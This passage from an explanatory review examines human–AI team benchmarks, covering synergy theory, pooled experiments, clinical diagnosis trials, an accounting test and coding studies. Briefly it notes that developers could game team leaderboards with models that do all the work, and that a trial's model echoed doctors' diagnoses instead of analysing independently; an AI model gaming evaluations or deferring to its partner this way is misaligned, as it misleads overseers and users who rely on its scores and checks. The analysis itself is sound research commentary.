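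Neither paper shows that a popular team benchmark would lead developers to build better partners. The accounting test gives a reason to doubt it, because a developer could raise uplift by making a model that does the whole job while the person just hands in the answers. A team leaderboard would then reward replacing people, which both papers argue should be discouraged. Ranking by synergy would expose such a system, and so would measuring the marginal value of human time, which would be zero. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's framework therefore contains a remedy if the organisers publish more than the team score.

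Proponents also claim that team tests measure qualities that standalone tests miss, such as helpfulness and interpretability. If a helpful system is one that people do better with, the claim about helpfulness is close to true by definition. Interpretability, how well a person can understand why a system gave its answer, is harder to measure. Teams may score well because they understood the model's reasons or because they copied its answers. To find out which, researchers would have to test teams using the same model with and without its explanations, and include cases where the model is wrong. The claim about interpretability is therefore about what a well-designed team test could measure.

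Asking users does not easily solve this problem. Imai and colleagues found that people's ratings of a session did not reliably reflect its quality relative to its cost. The transcripts were more informative, showing that in productive sessions the AI tended to ask its clarifying questions earlier. This is only an association, but it supports the Stanford lab's suggestion that designers keep transcripts.

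Haupt and Brynjolfsson also say centaur evaluations can be harder and more realistic than existing ones. The Stanford lab connects this to saturation, when models score so well that a test no longer separates them. The premise is sound, as the accounting results illustrate, but adding a person does not necessarily postpone saturation. On a fixed set of tasks, a sensible person using a strong model should score about as well as the model by accepting its answers, and may score higher by correcting a few mistakes. Opening an old benchmark to teams of people and models could therefore make it saturate sooner.

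Team tests last longer only if their tasks are harder. The forum post *Cyborg evals* recommends tasks that are easy for a person and an AI together but hard for the AI alone. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark, applies this principle. Its problems include complications meant to defeat a model working alone and tedious parts that are inefficient to do by hand. In the published results, models alone passed 0.67% of the time, people alone 18.89%, and people with AI 31.11%. These scores left plenty of room for improvement, but the designers had selected the tasks for that property, and one round of results can't show how long it will last. Difficult tasks also make tests of AI alone last longer. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best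 two averaged 65% without a human partner.

The production function provides a better argument for durability. Even when every team gets full marks, some use far less effort than others. Imai and colleagues found that interaction costs ranged from 854 to 60,324 weighted tokens, a 70-fold range, among travel-planning sessions in the top quality band. A benchmark that counts minutes and tokens can still distinguish between systems when quality scores no longer do.

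### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that building a system that adapts to its user, or that asks questions at the right time, is a technical problem in machine learning. They are answering a possible objection that this work belongs to human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, and not to AI research. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues argue that in many so-called human-in-the-loop systems the human is in control and the AI supports them, so an evaluation centred on the model neglects the expert's role.

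Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI researchers can't simply borrow the older field's methods. Its established ways of measuring trust or mental effort require questionnaires, trained observers, or participants who think aloud, and these don't scale to a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. A developer who wanted to train a model on such qualities would need a signal from the session logs, and would first have to show that the signal measures the right thing. This is fair, but it applies mainly to qualities like trust and effort. Researchers can count resolved issues and minutes without new methods, and studies of search engines and mammography software made comparable measurements decades ago.

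Both proposals keep standalone tests for systems that will act without a person controlling them. Haupt and Brynjolfsson include *f*ᵢ(*K*, 0) among the baselines, and Kulveit and colleagues make such tests the first tier. Kulveit and colleagues add that even driverless cars involve people: human drivers share the road with them, operators monitor the fleets, and some systems rely on a driver to take over when they reach their limits. A regulator would want to know how the car drives alone and how well those handovers go.

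Judging danger also requires both kinds of test. A team test is suited to the risk that a novice might use a model to make a weapon. But it doesn't measure whether an AI agent could break into computer networks with no one directing it. A team score could even be falsely reassuring in that case, because participants who use the system badly may achieve less with it than it can achieve alone.

### Progress on the Stanford evaluations

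Haupt and Brynjolfsson presented the proposal in July 2025 and later took it to a workshop at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, under the title *A Case for Centaur Evaluations*. *UpBench* (2025), other researchers' benchmark of AI agents on work from a real labour market, cites the paper in arguing that designers should include human feedback, and the way people and agents divide the work, in the evaluation. The Stanford lab describes its centaur evaluations as "currently being prepared" on an undated project page that gives no results. The lab's later publications include work by Haupt and others on how to combine benchmark items into one score, and Agent Island, a benchmark by Connacher Murphy that uses games among several agents to resist saturation.

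## Theory: when a team can beat its better member

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions. The person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one gives no clue about whether the other is right. The questions then fall into four groups.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56% | 14% |
| Person wrong | 24% | 6% |

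The person sees the AI's answer and has the last word. If the two agree, there is nothing to decide. If they disagree, one of them must be right, and the person has to pick. By overriding the AI when it is wrong, the person can rescue up to 14% of all answers. By overriding it when it is right, the person can spoil up to 24%. Since the AI is the better member here,

synergy = share of answers rescued − share of answers spoiled

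Suppose the person makes half of the possible rescues, which adds 7 percentage points. The person could also spoil 24% of all answers, and the team beats the AI only if the person spoils less than 7% of all answers, or about 29% of those at risk. Someone who overrides the AI at random in half of all disagreements rescues 7% of answers and spoils 12%, so the team scores 75%.

Now raise the AI to 95%. The person can rescue only 3.5% of answers and can spoil 28.5%. Half of the rescues add 1.75 points, so the person may spoil only about 6% of the spoilable answers. In general, the fraction of spoilable answers that the person spoils, divided by the fraction of possible rescues that the person makes, must stay below

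(*H* ÷ (1 − *H*)) × ((1 − *M*) ÷ *M*)

This limit is 0.58 for an AI that scores 80%, 0.12 at 95% and 0.02 at 99%. So as the AI improves, synergy requires better judgment about when to override it, and the team gains less from that judgment.

### Rescues and spoils in seven clinical studies

The same condition holds even when the members' errors aren't independent. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) classify each case by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. They assume that the team always keeps an answer that both members gave. If the AI is the more accurate member, synergy is positive exactly when rescues outnumber spoils. If the person is more accurate, the AI's advice must correct more of the person's answers than it makes wrong for synergy to be positive.

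They also cover teams that sometimes do abandon a shared answer. Synergy then requires

rescues − spoils > shared right answers abandoned − shared wrong answers corrected

together with the matching inequality for the AI's corrections of the person. This is close to bookkeeping. It assumes almost nothing about how people think, so it can't predict who will override well, but researchers can check it against simple counts.

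Campagner and colleagues did so for seven clinical studies. Clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from an AI and then gave a final answer. The advice came from a real system in the X-ray and colorectal studies and from a simulated one in the other five.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final answer | Rescues made | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 of 223 | 238 of 284 |
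| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 83 | 102 of 173 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 of 485 | 649 of 1,025 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 of 397 | 350 of 534 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 of 635 | 345 of 519 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,494 | 251 of 1,078 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 of 50 | 9 of 47 |

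Synergy was positive only in the last three studies, where the clinicians alone were slightly better than the AI. In the other four, the clinicians mostly kept their first diagnosis, right or wrong. They made 85% to 91% of the possible rescues, but also spoiled 59% to 84% of the answers they could spoil. Having to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may have encouraged this. Campagner and colleagues blame the four failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. The high rescue rate suggests a different cause, since these clinicians were correcting the AI freely.

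### Errors that people and machines share

Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because a blurred image is hard for both the person and the AI. If both were wrong on 15% of questions in the opening example instead of 6%, the weaker member could correct the stronger one on only 5% of questions.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) examined how far the errors of people and AI overlap. In the study, 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each. The correlation between the underlying confidence scores was about 0.4 for a person and a network, and roughly 0.7 for two people or two networks.

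In their model, each member's judgment carries a signal about the right category. If *h* and *m* are the strengths of the person's and the machine's signals relative to the noise in them, and *ρ* is the correlation, then

combined strength = √((*h*² + *m*² − 2*ρhm*) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²))

If each member's signal has a strength of 1, two people with a correlation of 0.7 reach a combined strength of 1.08, while a person and a machine with a correlation of 0.4 reach 1.20. At these correlations, a machine is a better partner than a second person as long as its signal is at least 79% as strong as the first person's. Once the machine's signal is more than about 27% stronger than the person's, pairing it with a second machine works better. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that mixed pairs did better only when the difference in accuracy fell within a fairly narrow range.

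The experiment counted a mixed pair as showing "complementarity" if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, which is a different test from synergy. The members' answers were combined by the statistical model, not by a person, and the model had learned from images with known answers how much weight to give each member. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the model used both members' confidence and a correction for their typical mistakes, and 63.6% when it used neither. The experiment therefore shows how much useful information two sets of answers contain, but not how much of it a person would use.

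People often count the same evidence twice when they combine an AI's judgment with their own. A doctor may treat an AI's recommendation as independent support for a diagnosis when both rest on the same blood test. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the harm this does. In its model, the person and the AI estimate a quantity from clues in a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who accounted for the overlap correctly would always add value to the AI, but the person in the model treats the two estimates as independent.

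Precision is the inverse of an estimate's variance. The formulas give these results for a person whose own clues are as informative as what everyone knew beforehand.

| Overlap | When synergy is positive |
|---|---|
| 45% | until the AI is about 1.5 times as precise as the person |
| 67% | while the AI is between 0.68 and 1.10 times as precise |
| 75% or more | never |

At 67% overlap, a person does worse with an AI below the lower limit than with no AI. At any overlap in the model, a sufficiently precise AI does better without the person, so Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform the team if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it. This agrees with the opening example, although the person's mistake here is double counting rather than careless overriding.

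### When synergy is impossible

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide a task into kinds of case, such as different types of patient record. For each kind, the person and the algorithm have an average error, and the team's error lies somewhere between the two. They prove that synergy can't be positive if

- the person's error and the algorithm's error are each the same for every kind of case,
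- one of them is at least as good as the other on every kind, or
- the team gives the person's judgment the same weight on every kind.

The random overrider fits the last condition. Overriding in half of all disagreements, whatever the question, gives exactly the average of 70% and 80%.

In one example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. The algorithm is better on one type of record, which makes up half of the total. The team gives the doctor's judgment a weight of 25% on those records and 75% on the rest.

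| | Doctor's error, types 1 and 2 | Algorithm's error, types 1 and 2 | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Contrasting strengths | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.45 |

The averages and the weights are the same in both rows, but only the second team beats the algorithm. When the algorithm has the lower average error, their general condition amounts to

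synergy = covariance − (person's average error − algorithm's average error) × average weight on the person

The covariance measures how closely the weight on the person tracks the person's advantage over the algorithm across kinds of case. It is 0.100 in the first row and 0.175 in the second. Subtracting the second term, which is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in both rows, gives a synergy of −0.025 grades in the first row and +0.05 in the second. Putting weight on the less accurate member therefore improves on the better member only if enough of that weight falls on cases where the less accurate member does better.

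Synergy is still possible when the same cases are hard for both members, as long as they are much harder for one than for the other. But a team with positive synergy can't improve on the person for every kind of case. That would require the algorithm to be better than the person on every kind, and Donahue and colleagues have ruled out synergy in that case. In the second row, the doctor's error on type 2 records rises from 0.35 to 0.46 with the algorithm's help. A benchmark that reports only the average would hide this increase from the patients it affects.

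All of this assumes that the team's error on each kind of case lies between its members' errors, so the result does not apply to a team that can correct a mistake both members made.

### No fixed rule is safe everywhere

A team that replaces judgment with a fixed rule, such as going with whoever is more confident, has no guarantee of doing well. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that both members give calibrated probabilities, meaning that among all cases a member rates as 90% likely to be a "yes", 90% are. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. A rule that does at least as well as the less accurate member in every setting must always follow the same member, except when the other is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities and following the more confident member don't meet this condition,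 so in some settings each does worse than both members.

However, calibration describes each member separately. An AI that gives "yes" a probability of 90% in 100 cases is calibrated if 10 of them turn out to be "no". But if the person leans towards "no" in exactly those 10 cases, the AI is wrong every time they disagree, even though it is 90% confident each time.

The theorem covers rules that take a separate probability for every case as input, so it is stronger than Campagner and colleagues suggest when they describe it as being about rules that consider only overall accuracy. But it shows only that each rule fails in some setting, which may not be common. Peng and colleagues identify two ways to avoid such failures. If the members' errors are independent, combining their judgments can work reliably, as with majority votes among independent jurors. Otherwise the team needs data on who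 tends to be right when the members disagree. Participants in a centaur evaluation can learn this only by seeing the AI succeed and fail.

### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate

Kulveit and colleagues rely on a result by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, which appeared at a conference the following year. In its model, a user sees an AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the problem without it. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *β* points, and solving costs *λ* points of effort. If the user is right with probability *a*, accepting pays when

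confidence ≥ *a* − *λ* ÷ (1 + *β*)

For a user who is always right, with an effort cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the user ignores the AI's answer, so whether that answer is right doesn't affect the team's result.

Suppose two models, C and D, answer the same 100 problems. Each model is always right when it is confident. When it is unsure, its confidence is below 75%.

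| | Confident answers | Unsure answers | Accuracy alone | Team's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 40, all right | 60, of which 42 right | 82% | 70 |
| Model D | 50, all right | 50, of which 25 right | 75% | 75 |

Model D is less accurate than Model C, but it leaves the user ten fewer problems to solve. Model C's extra accuracy comes entirely from answers that the user throws away.

Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected points instead of accuracy. On an artificial dataset designed to show the effect, a simple model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, while the team's actual average score rose from 0.59 to 0.65. On four real datasets, about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, actual scores fell with the new models, even where expected scores had risen. An exhaustive search with simplified data found models that slightly improved the team's results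 on two of the four. In all of these tests, a formula stood in for the human user. This work proves that the most accurate model can be the wrong choice for a team, but it is weak evidence that the difference is often large.

Other models support the same conclusion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that a less accurate AI can help a person more if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI that acts without anyone reviewing its choice, such as one that books flights. If users never trust it with business trips, its designer should focus its training on personal trips. Users may then hand over different trips, which changes the best design again. The paper proves that a team with the best delegate can outperform a team with the agent that is best alone by an arbitrarily large margin,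 and that finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general.

Even a system that is almost useless alone can be valuable in a team. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, independently of each other. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment, but after two it is 83%.

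So models can rank differently in team tests than in standalone tests. When the AI is the better member, though, a weaker model can overtake a stronger one only if its advantage in synergy exceeds its deficit in accuracy. In the opening example, perfect judgment would lift the team with the 80% model to 94%, which is still below what the 95% model scores alone. Team tests are therefore most likely to change the ranking of models with similar standalone scores.

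### From single decisions to hours of work

Nearly all of these results concern single decisions made with advice or delegation. Greenwood and colleagues call theirs arguably the simplest setting in which an AI acts for someone, and Amin and colleagues leave the question of how people learn from repeated use to later work. Many of the models also limit the team to the answers its members bring. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a team may choose an answer that neither the person nor the AI had proposed. Something similar happened in the colorectal study, where the final diagnosis was right in 245 of the 1,371 cases in which the clinician and the AI had both been wrong.

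These models fit an afternoon of work with a coding agent even less well. The person decides what to ask for, looks at half-finished work and changes the plan, and the agent's next output depends on all of that. A mistake in the first hour can ruin the work done in the third, or a test may catch it within a minute. Rescues and spoils are hard to count when there is no fixed list of answers, and a person who could in principle rescue a long piece of work may not have time to read it.

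*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for such work. It covers how a team reasons, remembers who knows what, and divides its attention, for example by letting the AI watch routine signals while people handle ambiguous ones. Designers can use it to decide what to record in a long session. It has no equations for predicting a team's score, so researchers have to measure synergy directly for this kind of work.

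## Pooled experiments: how often teams beat their better member

The best-known attempt to measure synergy across many tasks is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. A meta-analysis averages the results of separate experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept 74 of the 5,126 they found. Each experiment had to have human participants, all three scores (*H*, *M* and *T*) and enough detail to calculate an effect size.

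The 74 papers contained 106 experiments, which produced 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several interfaces or scored the work in more than one way. The statistical model accounted for which results came from the same experiment, so that a dozen conditions tested on one group of people would not count as a dozen independent findings.

| | Average effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
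| Uplift, all experiments | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy, person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy, AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an uplift of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But on average, the teams did worse than their better member. These averages don't show what share of teams achieved synergy, and the results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in synergy was not due to sampling error, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular team.

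### How uplift and synergy came apart

When the AI was better alone, the average team scored between its two members, as with the hotel reviews. The team beat the person alone by 0.74 standard deviations (its uplift) and trailed the AI alone by 0.54 (a synergy of −0.54), so the AI led the person by roughly 1.3. Working with the AI moved people a little more than halfway from their own score to the AI's.

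Where the person was better alone, uplift and synergy both averaged 0.46. The overall synergy of −0.23 combines these comparisons with those where the AI was better alone, which averaged −0.54. If the AI was better in about 70% of comparisons, the combined average would be about −0.24 (0.3 × 0.46 − 0.7 × 0.54). Including more tasks that people did better than the AI would have raised the average, even if the collaboration was no better.

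Poor judgment about when to trust the AI may not be the only cause of the losses. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. A person who favors their own answers hurts the team's performance only a little when they are the better member, but a lot when the AI is better.

The gap between decision and creation tasks is statistically significant, although the gain on creation tasks alone is not. Decision tasks ask people to choose from a fixed set of options, while creation tasks ask them to produce open-ended work, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in. But only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the analysis tested each factor in a separate regression, so it did not control for whether the person or the AI was stronger. If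 people were more often the stronger member on creation tasks, that could explain part of the gap.

A later result fits both explanations. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), a study of end-of-life care at one hospital, healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations. An estimated 85% of ratings were 4 or higher for physician-revised AI drafts, compared with 65% for physicians' own texts and 53% for the AI's. This is clear synergy on a creation task, but the physicians also scored higher than the AI when each worked alone.

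### How far to trust the averages

Leaving out any single experiment or paper barely changed the main results. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print favourable findings. They found signs of it for uplift but not for synergy, and chose not to correct for it, so the true average uplift may be lower than 0.64.

The age of the evidence is a bigger limitation. The literature search ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and about 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, usually with a program that offered a single answer. Today's models can hold a conversation, explain their answers and do most of a job. The meta-analysis is good evidence about how people use advice from a classifier, but much weaker evidence about how they would work with an agent that writes and tests a program.

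Accuracy may also be too narrow a measure. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, a rare mistake can be extremely harmful. A person who lowers the average score a little may still be worth including if they catch a few of those mistakes.

### People who never learned when the AI was wrong

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the same 74 papers and argues that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. The typical experiment was a single session with no practice and about 30 cases. Only ten of the papers included outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after they decide. Without it, people who overrule the AI don't find out whether they were right to do so.

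Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without feedback, and then repeated the comparison for experiments in which the AI explained its answers.

| | Number of effect sizes | Average synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

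The intervals for both feedback groups include zero, so the re-analysis does not establish that feedback produces positive synergy. The evidence that feedback makes a difference is weak overall but much stronger among experiments with explanations, where synergy was about 0.6 higher with feedback than without. Berger and colleagues found no clear difference in experiments without explanations. They conclude that an explanation helps mainly when people can check whether the AI deserves their trust. Otherwise, a fluent explanation for a wrong answer could make things worse.

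This would account for the 2024 results, where explanations made no significant difference on average. If they help with feedback and hurt without it, the two effects could cancel out. Vaccaro and colleagues had advised researchers to put less emphasis on explanations, and that advice looks premature if the re-analysis is right.

Feedback may not have caused the effect. None of the ten papers randomly assigned some people to receive feedback and others to go without, so the experiments with feedback may differ from the others in other ways. When Berger and colleagues added the other recorded factors to the model one at a time, the effect stayed in the same direction. But the 24 results with both feedback and explanations come from only four papers, on tasks such as predicting reoffending and classifying reviews. Only one of the ten feedback papers used a creation task, which was translating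 computer code.

The re-analysis may also understate learning, because most of the papers reported one average over all the cases, mixing people's first attempts with their later ones. In three datasets that recorded each decision, participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely over time, provided they had informative signals to learn from. A centaur evaluation could allow for this by giving participants practice cases with answers and scoring only the later cases. That would suit jobs in which people soon discover their mistakes. But many doctors learn the outcome of a diagnosis months later or never, so a test with instant feedback would overstate how well they would perform with AI.

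### Diagnosis with a stronger model

The pooled results are worst where the AI alone outperforms the person alone, as it now usually does on many written tasks. The clearest series of experiments on this situation comes from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult, unpublished cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with their ordinary reference sources, while the other half had only the ordinary sources. Graders who did not know who had written each answer gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

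The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Access to GPT-4 barely helped them, even though it scored 92% on its own.

The physicians made some use of the chatbot in every surviving transcript. One likely cause of the result is how they prompted it. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds and gave the model the whole case, while most of the physicians used chatbots less than once a month or had barely tried one. Goh and colleagues also warned against letting the model diagnose patients alone, because clinicians had already examined the patients, picked out the relevant facts and written them up before the test began.

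These results are from late 2023, and the participants were given an ordinary chatbot with no training in how to use it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians, but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, then the model listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both views. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75%, which rose to 82% after they saw the model's opinion and revised their answers. The model alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%.

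The redesign probably helped, but these doctors also used AI more often. About 39% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 12% of the GPT-4 group in the earlier trial. Everett and colleagues also had no separate control group. They took the unaided score from the first answers of the doctors who later revised them, and a second look at a case may help a little even without AI.

The transcripts revealed an easily missed flaw in the design. The model was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of cases where it had already received that answer, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it had not. This is a problem because an AI that repeats its partner's answers is less likely to catch the partner's mistakes.

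Training has had a similar result to redesign. In Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning with physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to spot its errors. Physicians who used GPT-4o averaged 71%, and those who used ordinary online resources averaged 43%, according to LUMS, the university where Qazi teaches. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that the model alone still scored 11.5 points more than the physicians who used it. Because both groups had the training, the trial doesn't measure how much the training itself contributed.

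One calculation puts these trials on a common footing. When the AI is the better member,

share of the AI's lead captured = (*T* − *H*) ÷ (*M* − *H*)

The share is 0% if the AI makes no difference, 100% if the team matches the AI, and above 100% only if synergy is positive.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Synergy | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74 | 92 | 76 | −16 | 11% |
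| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75 | 87 | 82 | −5 | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75 | 87 | 85 | −2 | 83% |
| Trial in Pakistan | 42.6 | 82.9 | 71.4 | −11.5 | 71% |

Teams in the later trials captured far more of the lead, but none reached 100%. Two smaller studies fit the pattern. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), on the same five cases, physicians averaged 29.0 points alone and 33.6 with AI, and the AI alone averaged 33.8. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians with the copilot did about as well as the AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference either way.

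### Twelve accountants and a perfect score

The accounting test that Barton reported in October 2026 is an extreme case of this trend. Mercor, the recruiting company that ran it, took on 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Its business is training AI, so it has a commercial interest in how people see AI's abilities. However, Barton is candid about the test's limits and says the company considered not publishing it.

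Mercor designed the study to measure how much AI helps accountants, but dropped that aim because Claude Opus 5's perfect score left, in Barton's words, "no room to measure uplift". The perfect score ruled out only positive synergy, and uplift could still have been large.

A team condition would still have been informative. The diagnosis trials show that people with access to an excellent model can score well below it. Accountants with Claude might have scored 100% or 70%, and a firm that requires an accountant to sign off the books would want to know which. Mercor published no team score, so the comparison gives *H* and *M* but not *T*.

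It also covers a narrow part of the job. The 12 participants were licensed accountants with about five and a half years' experience on average, but they had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company whose books they were closing. Mercor had built the tasks to defeat AI models, so they contained hidden requirements, and one overlooked number could ruin a score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score about 30%. The tasks were also simplified versions of a harder benchmark, on which Mercor lists a top score of 71.5%. A good accountant might still be able to improve on the AI's work in the full version.

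### Do team scores expire?

One reading of these results is that team scores will be useful only temporarily. As the AI improves, people have fewer of its mistakes to correct, so there is less room for synergy. On the accounting tasks, that room disappeared in about eighteen months. If other kinds of work follow the same pattern, team benchmarks will soon measure only how closely people copy the AI's answers.

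The other reading is that negative synergy is a failure of collaboration that better design and training can repair. Teams do seem to waste useful human knowledge. Qazi's team found that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, often where it had missed warning signs or context. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models together were more accurate than people alone or AI models alone. Those groups combined separate answers, so nobody had to decide whom to trust.

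Dividing the cases is another way to avoid that decision. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a keynote in which the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described a randomized study of 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet they did no better on average with its help because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, leaving the rest to doctors, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure. The idea is promising, but Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

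The trials support the second reading more on uplift than on synergy. Better workflows have brought doctors much closer to the model's score, but a doctor could also reach that score by copying every answer. Training has limits too. In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The first reading is surely right about synergy on tasks that have clear answers and that a model already performs almost perfectly.

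The team score can still be useful when the model alone does better than the team. Where law or prudence keeps a person in charge, *M* − *T* is the accuracy lost by involving them, and it matters more as the model improves. A hospital could use it to choose between two ways of working with the same model. In medicine and accounting, the AI's lead has so far been measured on cases and files that people had prepared. Those results are little evidence of how well it would interview a frightened patient or find out from a client why an invoice is missing.

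An experiment could separate the two readings more directly. Researchers would randomly assign some participants to practise with a current model and see the right answers. They would then test all participants, and the model alone, on new cases, including some the model gets wrong. If the participants who had practised caught those errors without changing more of the model's right answers to wrong ones, the original failure was at least partly due to people not having learned to work with the model. If they only deferred to the model more often, their scores would rise towards *M* but not above it.

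## Benchmarks run with real participants

The main diagnosis trials each gave doctors a single model, so they can't show whether a better model would have helped them more. Researchers have to compare several models to find that out.

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested how people performed with four early language models. Their framework, HALIE, covers conversation, exam questions, crosswords, summaries and metaphors. For the exam questions, 342 crowd workers took quizzes drawn from MMLU, answering half the questions with a model's help and half without. People working with TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, got 69% right. With the other three models, they got between 48% and 54%.

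Models with better standalone scores were usually better assistants, but there were exceptions. On nutrition, the model with the worst standalone accuracy helped people most. On American foreign policy, the model Jumbo had the lowest standalone score and Davinci the highest, yet people did better with Jumbo. Each subject had only six questions, so one or two unusual questions could have caused these reversals.

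In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 243 programmers, most of them students. Each had 35 minutes to finish as many short coding tasks as possible, either without AI or with one of seven models. Without AI, a task took about 400 seconds on average. Programmers using GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, while those using the weakest model, CodeLlama-7b, took 10 seconds more. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed.

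Better models helped more, but not in proportion to their scores on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b, and people finished tasks about 23% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only about 8% faster with it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond some point, higher benchmark scores may bring little practical benefit. But with about 30 people per group, the interval for that 8% runs from 11% slower to 25% faster, so a substantial further gain is possible.

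The type of task mattered too. People with AI spent 26% less time on tasks that involved rearranging data, but 11% more on algorithmic problems. AI seemed to help least on these algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval, a benchmark that researchers use to rank models.

Programmers' preferences did not match how much the models helped them. They accepted 5% of the code that CodeLlama-34b suggested and 15% of what GPT-3.5 suggested, although the two models saved them similar amounts of time. Ranking the models by acceptance rate would therefore have underrated CodeLlama-34b.

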